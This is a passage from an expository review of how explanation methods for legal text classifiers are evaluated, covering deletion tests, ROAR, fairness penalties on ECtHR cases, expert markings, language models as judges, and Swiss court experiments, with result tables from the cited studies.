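A perfect explanation can score worse on one model than on another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that add up the contributions of four words. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the words in order from largest contribution to smallest gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one word.

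Edin and colleagues found large differences of this kind among trained models of the BERT and GPT-2 families. On short reviews, the highest possible average was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They correct for this by searching for the best and worst possible orders of removal:

normalised score = (score − worst) / (best − worst).

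In their tests, the correction often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of methods on a single model. A law firm choosing a highlighting method for one classifier can therefore probably skip the correction. Someone comparing two classifiers needs it, even if the classifiers differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

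An exact search is practical only for very short texts. An approximate search took about ten minutes for each 512-token text on a data-centre processor, and one dataset of news articles needed a search 200 times as wide. Searching over paragraphs would be faster, but an ECtHR case of 43 paragraphs would still take roughly 9,000 runs at the usual width.

### Unfamiliar texts and retraining

Deleting passages produces texts unlike those in the training data, so a change in the output may come from the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour cut their classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. But new models trained on the altered photographs reached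 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Applied to text, it works as follows:

1. Score the tokens of every training and test document with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of tokens, such as 10%, with an uninformative token.
3. Train new models on the altered training documents and measure their accuracy on the altered test documents.
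4. Do the same after replacing random tokens, and compare the results.

If removing the highlighted text lowers accuracy more than removing random text does, the highlighting method found informative text. On three image datasets, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random choice.

ROAR can underrate a good method when facts overlap, because a new model can learn to use the log entry once the direct report has gone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by recalculating the scores after each round of masking, so that the log entry can be masked next. It tested the encoder classifier RoBERTa and an older type of network on eight text datasets, using a scale on which 0% means no better than random and 100% means that accuracy collapses immediately. The results show that a method's success on one task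 is weak evidence of its success on another. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 35% on film reviews but −28% on a set of artificial reading puzzles, while plain gradients scored 25% on the reviews and 34% on the puzzles.

Retraining introduces a different problem, because the deletions can reveal the label. Suppose software masks "beaten" in cases labelled as violations of Article 3, where the word supports the label, but leaves it in the other cases. A model retrained on these texts could learn that "beaten" indicates no violation. Its accuracy would stay high, and the explanation would look less faithful than it is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry highlights.

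ROAR's most serious limitation is that it tests retrained models instead of the original. It measures what those models can learn from the remaining text, but a court wants to know what influenced the classifier it uses.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) prepares the model for deletions during fine-tuning to avoid giving it unfamiliar inputs later. The method leaves half of each batch of texts intact and masks a random share of the tokens in the other half, from none to all. After this, the model can process masked texts without retraining. A statistical test compares its internal activity on those texts with its activity on similarly masked validation texts. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

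The researchers used this approach with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Methods that mask tokens generally produced more faithful scores than gradient methods. The approach works only for a model that has received the special training, so it can't help with a commercial model or a classifier already in use.

This training also settles what should replace the deleted text, an otherwise arbitrary choice. Cutting sentence 6 out of the letter case leaves a coherent shorter document, while replacing it with a row of mask tokens shows that something is missing. Some models, such as GPT-2, have no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used GPT-2's end-of-text token instead. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. If a model hasn't had this training, a tester can at least repeat the test with several replacements and report how much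 the score varies.

### A fairness penalty on ECtHR cases

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used deletion tests to examine whether trying to make a legal classifier fairer also affects its highlights. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, an encoder pretrained on legal text, to predict alleged violations of ten Convention articles in a collection of 11,000 ECtHR cases. About 80% of the training cases exceeded the 512-token limit, so the model received only the beginning and end of each of those cases.

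Their fairness penalty draws on a psychological theory that people stereotype groups mainly by warmth and competence. It uses 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable". For each pair that occurs in a batch of training texts, the penalty is

max(0, cos(h₁, h₂) + 0.5),

where h₁ and h₂ are the model's vectors for the two words. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so training pushes the words apart until the cosine reaches −0.5. The researchers chose the penalty's strength for classification performance, not for fairness.

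They trained the model with and without the penalty, using five random seeds. To measure disparity, they compared how often the model predicted a violation for two groups of cases, and averaged the difference over the seven articles with enough data. They highlighted text in 200 test cases using SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled deletions. They then kept the top 1%, 5% or 10% of tokens and masked the rest. They repeated the test with integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

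| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Disparity, gender words | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Disparity, ethnicity words | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency gap, SHAP, top 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency gap, SHAP, top 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Sufficiency gap, SHAP, top 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |
| Sufficiency gap, integrated gradients, top 1% | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| Sufficiency gap, integrated gradients, top 5% | 0.126 | 0.195 |
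| Sufficiency gap, integrated gradients, top 10% | 0.124 | 0.257 |

The penalty worsened the SHAP gap in every seed and at every length, while comprehensiveness barely changed. Disparity stayed about the same, and no change came near 0.05, the size the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. A second measure, based on error rates, improved slightly for gender words and worsened slightly for ethnicity words.

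As a control, El Kacemi and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that "honest" might be matched with an unrelated word. The shuffled penalty widened the SHAP gap at 5% from 0.123 to 0.162, again in all five seeds, and left disparity and accuracy almost unchanged. Pushing arbitrary words apart was enough to produce the effect, so the theory about warmth and competence can't explain it. The effect was less consistent in other encoders. The gap widened in two of three seeds for both RoBERTa and the general-purpose BERT, and the average change for BERT was close to zero.

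It's less clear that the highlights became less faithful. Without the penalty, keeping about 51 tokens instead of five narrowed the SHAP gap by only 0.001, and with the penalty, keeping more tokens widened the gap. Keeping more of the relevant text would normally bring the output closer to the original prediction, so the hundreds of mask tokens may have affected the output more than the highlight did. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masked texts are unfamiliar to the model and recommend tests that avoid masking.

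They also counted any change in probability, up or down, so a highlight made up of the strongest supporting words could score worse for raising the probability above its original value. They compared two models without the normalisation that Edin and colleagues recommend, so the penalty may have changed the range of possible scores instead of the quality of the highlights.

The disparity result has its own weakness because the researchers assigned cases to groups by keyword. The gender list includes both "she" and "he", so the comparison is between 931 cases that contain a gendered word and 69 that don't, rather than between women and men. The ethnicity comparison, with 136 cases against 864, is more informative, but a word such as "minority" may describe a legal issue rather than the applicant.

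*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) found that fairness and explanation quality were largely unrelated on ECtHR data. The study used RoBERTa classifiers on 4,500 cases and compared accuracy for cases against Eastern European states with accuracy for the rest. The gap was 0.2 points for the ordinary classifier, which left little to improve, and 0.5 to 3.0 points after four kinds of fairness training. On the study's sufficiency measure, where higher is better, the ordinary classifier scored 77.4 and the fairness-trained ones 77.0 to 78.8. Three select-then-predict models matched the reference paragraphs better than the ordinary classifier did, but their gaps between the two groups were no smaller.

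The stable sufficiency scores don't contradict the later study. Brandl and colleagues calculated them with a separate, larger RoBERTa model to judge all the highlights by the same standard. The scores therefore measure whether another model could predict the label from the highlight, and could miss a change in how the explained model uses the text. Neither study supports treating better highlights as evidence of a fairer classifier. Testing whether a classifier treats groups differently requires comparing its predictions for those groups.

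### Better scores without better highlights

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They raised the deletion scores of BERT classifiers while leaving the classifiers' predictions and highlights on ordinary texts essentially unchanged.

They added a second BERT model that detects whether an input is an ordinary text, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier. The system returns a probability of 1 for the predicted label when the input is a highlight on its own, and 0 when the highlight has been removed. In the letter case, this trick would raise the comprehensiveness of sentences 2 and 6 from 0.30 to 0.90 and change the sufficiency gap from 0.07 to −0.10.

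On film reviews, the trick raised the average comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights reached 0.65 with the trick, while LIME, the best method without it, scored 0.38. The trick worked even though the detector was wrong for 6% to 15% of the film-review inputs.

A developer could inflate the scores without meaning to deceive anyone. Chan and colleagues' UNIREX system, for example, trains a classifier and its highlighter directly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This training may make the classifier rely more on the highlighted words, or it may only change how the classifier responds to incomplete texts. Either change could raise the two scores, so they no longer provide an independent test.

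One proposed fix, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator to predict correct labels from randomly masked texts. It is designed to detect select-then-predict systems that encode the label in their choice of text, for example by extracting a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. If the evaluator can't predict the label from the extracted text, the text probably encodes the label instead of providing evidence for it.

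Hsia and colleagues also gamed this test. They took only the label from the classifier, then highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator was right for 83.7% of these highlights, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. An outside tester could make gaming harder by choosing deletions that the developer can't anticipate, but a high score would still not rule out gaming.

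### What a good score supports

In the letter case, a comprehensiveness of 0.70 means only that this classifier's probability of "violation" falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when software cuts sentences 2, 3 and 6 from this text. The figure could differ after retraining, in another prisoner's case, or if mask tokens replaced the missing sentences. It also does not make the highlight convincing to a lawyer, as Namazov and colleagues found. A developer who publishes such a score should therefore state the model version and the kind of deletion, and give the score for random highlights of the same length.

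## Comparisons with the passages lawyers mark

Deletion tests compare a highlight with the model's behaviour, but many legal studies instead compare it with passages that a lawyer or court picked out. These studies assume that a sound model should rely on roughly the same text.

### Where the reference passages come from

Gold markings are made by hand by an expert. For their 2021 dataset, Chalkidis and colleagues had a lawyer with experience of ECtHR cases mark the paragraphs that supported the applicants' allegations in 50 test cases. Silver markings come from the court's own text. When judges rule on a complaint, they often cite numbered paragraphs of the facts with phrases such as "see paragraphs 2 and 4", and software can collect these numbers by pattern matching. The dataset's silver markings cover an average of 24% of the paragraphs in the training cases and 31% in the test cases.

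Silver markings, which are taken from the paragraphs judges cite, take almost no work to produce. But judges may cite a paragraph only to recount the procedure or reject an argument. The markings also cover the case as a whole, so they don't show which paragraph matters for which article.

Gold markings depend on the expert's instructions. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, told their experts which articles the applicant had invoked, but not how the Court had ruled. The experts predicted the outcome for each article and marked the words that supported their own prediction. Xu and colleagues withheld the ruling because experts who disagree with an outcome may explain it poorly. Namazov and colleagues instead told their expert that the Court had found a violation, which could reasonably lead the same lawyer to mark different passages.

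Researchers often measure the match between two sets of markings with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose one lawyer marks sentences 2 and 6 of the letter case and another marks sentences 2, 3 and 6. They agree on five of the six sentences, so the observed agreement is 0.83. If they had marked two and three sentences at random, they would have agreed on three of the six on average, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.2 to 0.4 counts as fair and 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate.

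### Finding the passage in litigation documents

In US litigation, each side must hand over documents that fall within the other side's requests. Attorneys call these documents responsive, and companies spend millions of dollars on document review to find them. A document is responsive if any passage in it is relevant, so the label depends on its text and not on how a judge weighs it. This makes document review a comparatively easy setting for highlights.

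*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used 688,294 documents from a concluded legal matter. Attorneys had labelled 41,739 of them as responsive and, for each one, highlighted the text that justified the label. The researchers kept only the documents whose highlighted passage was 10 to 250 words long and could be located exactly, which left 23,791. Before this filtering, the passages averaged 52 words.

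The classifier was logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler model than BERT. Chhatwal and colleagues split each document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words and used the classifier to score each snippet as if it were a whole document. They also trained a second classifier on the attorneys' passages. A snippet counted as correct if it overlapped at all with the attorney's passage.

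In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on the same documents with a stricter rule, which required the overlap to exceed half the length of the snippet or the attorney's passage, whichever was shorter. They compared scoring each snippet alone with leave-one-out. The table shows how often the top 50-word snippets included a correct one.

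| Snippets shown | Snippet alone, any overlap | Classifier trained on attorneys' passages, any overlap | Snippet alone, stricter rule | Leave-one-out, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 48% | 35% | 34% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% | 57% | 54% |
| 5 | 75% | 79% | 69% | 65% |

These figures cover all the responsive documents. The results under the stricter rule were one or two points lower for the 75% that the classifier scored highest, which are the ones it would flag in practice.

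Neither study tested random snippets, but their success rate can be roughly estimated. An average document had 39 overlapping snippets, about four of which would touch a 52-word passage. Under the lenient rule, one random snippet would therefore succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed about 44% of the time. The classifier did much better than that, although its 75% success rate with five snippets is less impressive when compared with 44%.

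An attorney who read only the top snippet would skip about 920 of the 970 words in an average responsive document, but in more than half of the documents the snippet would miss the passage the reviewing attorney had marked. Some of these misses may be harmless, because a document can contain several responsive passages. Mahoney and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out did slightly worse for the same reason, since one passage can stand in for another, as the log entry does in the letter case.

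The snippet scores also revealed mislabelled documents. Mahoney and colleagues trained a classifier to find emails about manatee protection among the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One long email chain scored 35 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, because most of it dealt with administrative matters. But a snippet opposing boat races in manatee habitat scored 87, while the rest of the chain scored 3. A reader could see from the snippet alone that the classifier had mislabelled the chain.

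Most legal teams don't have marked passages to test against, because marking a passage takes an attorney longer than labelling the whole document. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, therefore tested snippets only by deleting them, in three other legal matters and again with logistic regression. They trained a new classifier on the snippets that the original one had scored highest. In the first matter, deleting the snippets that the new classifier chose lowered the document's score by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.47 for those the original chose. Both averages were 0.31 in the second matter, and they were 0.52 and 0.34 in the third.

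Part of the improvement came from removing more text. In the first matter, the new classifier's highlights averaged 190 tokens, compared with 94 for the original's. The study had no attorneys' markings, so it also can't show whether the extra text was responsive.

### Early comparisons in court cases

A court's decision depends on legal rules and earlier cases as well as the facts, so it is less clear which passages a model should rely on. The Indian Legal Documents Corpus, which Malik and colleagues published in 2021, was an early attempt to collect expert explanations on a large scale. It contains 34,816 judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to April 2020, according to *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024). Legal experts marked explanatory sentences in 56 of the cases. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023)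 reports that they also ranked the explanations by importance to the decision.

Malik and colleagues masked parts of the judgments to see which ones affected a model's prediction. They found that the importance experts assigned to the text differed from the importance masking revealed, according to the summary in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024).

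The 2021 study by Chalkidis and colleagues instead used a BERT-based select-then-predict model, so the highlights were not post-hoc explanations. Extra terms in the training objective encouraged useful selections, for example by penalising the model for choosing too many or too few paragraphs. Xu and colleagues describe the match between the model's selections and the expert's markings as fairly limited.

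### Paragraphs cited by the European Court

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations against silver markings in 2,770 ECtHR cases. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT to label each Convention article as violated, alleged but not violated, or not alleged. The model's F1 scores for these labels were 78, 17 and 96 out of 100, respectively. It recognised only 87 of the 842 instances in which the applicant had alleged a violation and the Court had found none.

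The study used two explanation methods. The first was integrated gradients, with the token scores added up for each paragraph. The second was a contrastive method, which is meant to explain why the model chose one label over another, such as "violated" over "alleged but not violated". It masks each paragraph and measures the effect on the part of the model's internal vector that separates the two labels.

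Staliūnaitė and colleagues then checked whether the paragraphs the Court cited tended to receive higher scores. They used two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, which range from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical order). The table gives Spearman's correlation.

| Correct label | Integrated gradients | Contrastive method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
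| Alleged but not violated | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Not alleged | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Across both measures, the correlations for the two methods had absolute values between 0.003 and 0.094, and the highest was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared particular pairs of labels, the correlations ranged from −0.065 to 0.020. The lowest came from asking why the model chose "violated" over "alleged but not violated", which is the comparison closest to the question before a judge. In that comparison, the paragraphs the Court cited scored slightly lower than the others.

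The last row of the table is weak evidence, because there is little reason for the cited paragraphs to explain why an applicant did *not* invoke some other article. The first row is more informative. The model predicted violations fairly well, yet its scores were almost unrelated to the paragraphs the Court cited. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also replicated the results with Longformer, an encoder that accepts longer texts, so LEGAL-BERT's 512-token limit doesn't explain them.

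A custody dispute illustrates the weak correlations. The applicant alleged violations of Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) and Article 8, but the Court found only a violation of Article 8. The model correctly predicted no violation of Article 6. The contrastive method ranked highest a paragraph in which a court dismissed the applicant's request because he had not submitted the required documents. The Court had also cited this paragraph, which helps explain why the trial was fair. The second-ranked paragraph was also relevant to the dispute, but it described the other parent's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers read as favouring the applicant.

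The study also used concept erasure to test whether the model used legal concepts. This technique removes the part of the model's internal vector that a simple classifier can use to detect a concept. If the model relies on the concept, its predictions should then get worse. Staliūnaitė and colleagues erased seven types of legal argument and 20 factors relevant to a fair trial, using cases in which legal experts had annotated these concepts.

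Predictions changed little. The largest fall in F1, from 0.39 to 0.13 for the label "alleged but not violated", was not statistically significant. On a separate development set, erasing argument types raised the F1 for the same label from 0.13 to as much as 0.50. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that there were too few cases to measure this label reliably.

For 11 of the 20 fair-trial factors, the simple classifier had an F1 of zero on the test cases even before the erasure, so the technique could hardly remove information that the classifier hadn't found. The model may not have represented those factors at all, which would support the researchers' conclusion that it doesn't reason like a lawyer. Alternatively, there may have been too few examples for the classifier to detect them.

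### Namazov's corrected dataset and deletion tests

Namazov and colleagues compared deletion tests with a lawyer's judgment of the same highlights. Because many "non-violations" in the older data were inadmissible complaints, they first built a new dataset from the Court's public database, with cases up to December 2025. They excluded cases the Court had not decided on the merits and cases in which it found the same article both violated and not violated. They also identified violations that the database didn't state directly, for example when the Court awarded compensation.

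About 390,000 entries yielded 15,221 cases with a violation and only 1,573 without one. The researchers used all the non-violations and an equal number of violations in their experiments. A hierarchical version of LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 of 0.77. It did better on Article 8 (0.83) than on Article 6 (0.76), perhaps because Article 6 cases, which concern fair trials, involve more complicated procedure.

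The researchers then used two methods to highlight the text behind the classifier's predictions. MaRC searches for text that preserves the label when everything else is hidden, and ISR picks the best of several scoring methods for each case. The table compares them with random highlights and some of ISR's component methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are normalised, so higher is better for both. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 when it is given only the highlighted text and when it is given only the rest.

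| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, highlight only | F1, highlight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

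MaRC did best on the first two measures by a wide margin. ISR clearly beat random highlights on comprehensiveness, which is close to the quantity ISR maximises, but barely beat them on sufficiency. Integrated gradients, the method Staliūnaitė and colleagues relied on, did no better than chance on comprehensiveness.

The methods rank differently in the F1 columns. Attention highlights preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, although their sufficiency was close to that of random highlights. F1 counts only whether the label is correct, while sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains. The methods also highlighted different amounts of text. When Namazov and colleagues instead masked the same share of tokens for every method and retrained the classifier, attention did best and ISR beat MaRC. Which method appears most faithful therefore depends on the deletion test.

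### The ten-case expert review

For the second part of the study, Namazov and colleagues chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A read the facts and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then read three sets of highlights for each case, from MaRC, ISR and Expert A, without the surrounding text. For each set, Expert B answered two questions:

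- Do the passages, taken together, support the finding of a violation?
- Are they sufficient to conclude that a violation occurred, or is more information necessary?

Four legal experts had used twelve pilot cases to develop the guidelines for these judgments. ISR's highlights failed both criteria in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

The main cause was that many highlights were unreadable. They included "stated that, based", which has no subject, and "non-enforcement (section 74)", which has no verb. Others stopped just before a key legal fact. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat and an eviction, ISR produced 25 fragments that Expert B called random words, such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5".

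In that example, 14 of the 25 fragments run across a paragraph number, and a lawyer would find such fragments useless whatever the cause. The classifier may have been responding to the judgment's layout, or the scoring methods may have given high scores to punctuation and numbers that the network uses for some other purpose.

Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's highlights as far more sufficient, though they don't report how many passed. Expert A usually marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages, which kept the events in order. This produced 91 passages for the ten cases, compared with 108 from ISR and 168 from MaRC. Expert A marked 3,959 tokens in total and MaRC marked 5,183, so greater length doesn't explain the better result.

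The comparison still favoured the human highlights in one respect. Expert A knew that the Court had found a violation and selected text to support that finding, and Expert B judged whether the text did so. MaRC and ISR selected text by its effect on the classifier, whether or not it made a good argument. Expert B's verdicts also don't distinguish highlights that marked irrelevant facts from those that cut a relevant fact in half. Expanding each fragment to a full sentence would fix only the second fault.

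An earlier round of the study suggests that both faults were common. Legal experts judged each passage separately in five other cases, with the surrounding text available for context. They found only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The researchers later dropped this measure because single passages conveyed so little.

The small sample limits what can be concluded from these results. One person made the main judgments, all ten cases ended in a violation, and only one encoder classifier was tested. Expert review is also expensive. Even this small study cost thousands of euros.

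### Language models as judges

Namazov and colleagues tested whether software could replace the expert by giving Expert B's two questions to three open generative models. Each model judged the same 30 sets of highlights, first with instructions alone and then with four of Expert B's assessments as examples. The table gives each model's agreement with Expert B, measured by kappa.

| Model | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples | Support, no examples | Support, with examples |
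|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

The best result, Llama's 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The intervals for the other results include zero, so the models may have agreed with Expert B no more than chance would predict. All three models agreed with the expert on the fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia*, but those fragments were gibberish, which is easy to recognise. A useful judge would also have to assess highlights that read well but omit an important fact.

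Agreement between models was a poor guide to agreement with a lawyer. When the researchers rewrote Expert B's comments in more formal language and used them as examples, Gemma and Mixtral's agreement with each other on sufficiency was 0.87, but their agreement with Expert B was only about 0.2. Much stronger models are now available and might do better, but a developer would have to compare one with lawyers on more than 30 examples before using it.

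### What a mismatch can mean

A highlight can differ from a lawyer's markings for at least three reasons. The explanation may misrepresent which text the model relied on, the model may rely on the wrong facts, or lawyers may disagree about which passages to mark.

In the letter case, suppose a lawyer marks sentences 2 and 6 while a tool highlights only sentence 4, about the earlier convictions. Removing sentence 4 leaves the invented classifier's probability at 0.90, so the tool has probably misrepresented the classifier. If the probability had fallen to 0.60, the highlight would have been accurate, but the classifier would have had a serious fault. Now suppose the tool highlights sentences 3 and 6. The reference itself may then be in dispute, because the lawyer may regard the log entry in sentence 3 as mere repetition while a colleague might mark it as the best proof that staff opened the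 letter.

The results of Staliūnaitė and colleagues are compatible with all of these possibilities, because a correlation with the Court's citations can't distinguish between them. Namazov and colleagues provide more evidence because they also ran deletion tests. MaRC's highlights did well on those tests and poorly in the lawyer's evaluation, which suggests that the classifier did respond to text a lawyer would reject. But MaRC could also have found fragments that affect the classifier only when the rest of the text is missing. ISR's highlights had low sufficiency, so they may also have misrepresented the classifier.

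Xu and colleagues tested how far lawyers agree on which passages to mark. Two specialists in human rights law marked the facts of 40 ECtHR cases separately for each article the applicant had invoked, which gave 76 pairs of markings. The cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 per article and the other 373. Kappa between the two experts, calculated word by word, averaged only 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Thirteen of the 76 pairs reached moderate agreement.

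Some of this disagreement came from unclear questions. The Court's database often lists only the main allegation, and about a quarter of the cases that Xu and colleagues checked had missing or inconsistent entries. On allegations missing from the database, the experts' average kappa was 0.09, compared with 0.28 on the rest. Average kappa was also lower for Article 6 (0.15) than for other articles (0.26). Article 6 covers many separate rights, and the experts didn't know which the applicant had invoked. They also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs.

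More precise instructions might therefore improve agreement, but some disagreement would probably remain because the Convention's wording is deliberately abstract and lawyers can justify the same outcome in different ways. The experts also reported that they might pick the same facts but interpret them differently, which a highlight can't show.

Xu and colleagues then compared the passages both experts marked with the text that integrated gradients highlighted for six encoder classifiers of the BERT family. Average kappa between a classifier and an expert was between 0.09 and 0.12, about half the agreement between the experts. Lawyers' disagreement is probably not the whole explanation, because the classifiers should then have matched each expert about as well as the experts matched each other.

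This comparison may be too strict, because the experts marked long passages while integrated gradients scored individual words. Scattered words would match a long passage poorly even if the method had found the right part of the case. Comparing whole paragraphs would be more lenient, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may overstate the match.

Three of the study's classifiers read the text of the relevant article together with the facts. This raised their macro-F1 from between 75 and 76 to about 81 but hardly changed their agreement with the experts, a result that is hard to blame on the experts themselves. A developer therefore can't assume that a more accurate classifier relies on facts that lawyers consider more relevant, or that an explanation method will reveal those facts if the classifier does rely on them.

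A close match can be just as ambiguous. Software that marked every sentence containing "without consent" would agree with many lawyers about the letter case, but it would mark the same sentence whichever classifier made the prediction, even one that relied on the prisoner's convictions.

### Fluent explanations rated by advocates

Lawyers respond much more favourably to explanations written in full sentences. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals. A generative model first extracts the parties' positions and the individual legal decisions described in the document. It then summarises the appeal court's ruling and compares it with what the appellant wanted, which gives the label "granted" or "dismissed". Finally, it uses the label to write an explanation under fixed headings, such as the facts, the applicable law and the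 reasoning.

Three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four models. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on clarity of writing, linking between the facts and the predicted outcome, and usefulness to a legal professional. The table shows these ratings next to each model's F1 for predicting the outcome on PredEx, a set of 3,044 appeals.

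| Model | Prediction F1 | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.5 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

Mistral-7B was the least accurate model, but the advocates rated its explanations second on every criterion. A convincing explanation was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in this comparison. This is possible because linking measures an explanation's connection to the *predicted* outcome, so a well-argued explanation of a wrong prediction could earn full marks.

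These ratings measure plausibility. The advocates had the case document, the predicted outcome and the explanation, and could not tell from these what had influenced the model. The system also looks for sentences in which the court announces its ruling and uses the last of them in its summary, so an explanation can sound like good legal reasoning because it repeats the court's own.

The advocates agreed with one another fairly well, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.70, far above the 0.24 that Xu and colleagues found. The two figures don't conflict, because judging a finished explanation is a different task from choosing the important passages in a long document. Lawyers may agree that an explanation reads well even if they would each have marked different facts.

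Nair and Anish tested how much each stage of their system contributed. With GPT-4o mini on 56 appeals, leaving out the extraction of individual decisions lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 71.7% and the linking score from 4.96 to 4.10. The extracted decisions as a group therefore affected the predicted label, but the researchers did not remove individual facts to see whether those cited in an explanation had influenced the prediction.

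## Changing the case and reading the model's internal states

An explanation implies how the model would treat a slightly different case. If an explanation of the letter case attributes "violation" to the lack of consent, changing "without consent" to "with consent" should lower the probability of that label. If the explanation leaves out the prisoner's earlier convictions, changing "two earlier convictions" to "no earlier convictions" should make little difference. In an intervention experiment, researchers make one such change, keep the rest of the text fixed, and check whether the effect on the label matches what the explanation implies.

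Unlike a deletion, a substitution leaves a complete case, so the model is less likely to react to a gap in the text. But editing one sentence can change the legal meaning of another. If the prisoner had consented, the government would have had nothing to justify, so the edit to sentence 2 also changes the legal meaning of sentence 6.

### Court names in Swiss cases

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) used both deletion and substitution. Its encoder classifiers, all hierarchical BERT-family models, used the facts of each case to predict whether the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland approved or dismissed the request. The cases were in German, French or Italian.

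Three legal experts read the full decisions in 108 cases and marked which parts of the facts supported the outcome and which opposed it, treating the rest as neutral. The researchers then took the 74 cases in the test set and removed one to four sentences with the same marking at a time, which produced about 28,000 shortened texts. They classified the removed text as supporting the model's prediction if the model's confidence fell, and as opposing the prediction if confidence rose.

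The table gives F1 scores for how well this matched the experts' "supports" markings. The last column is the score for calling every removed passage supporting, which can be calculated from the number of texts of each kind.

| Language | Six models | Every passage "supports" |
|---|---|---|
| German | 15 to 27 | 18 |
| French | 40 to 49 | 56 |
| Italian | 11 to 20 | 4 |

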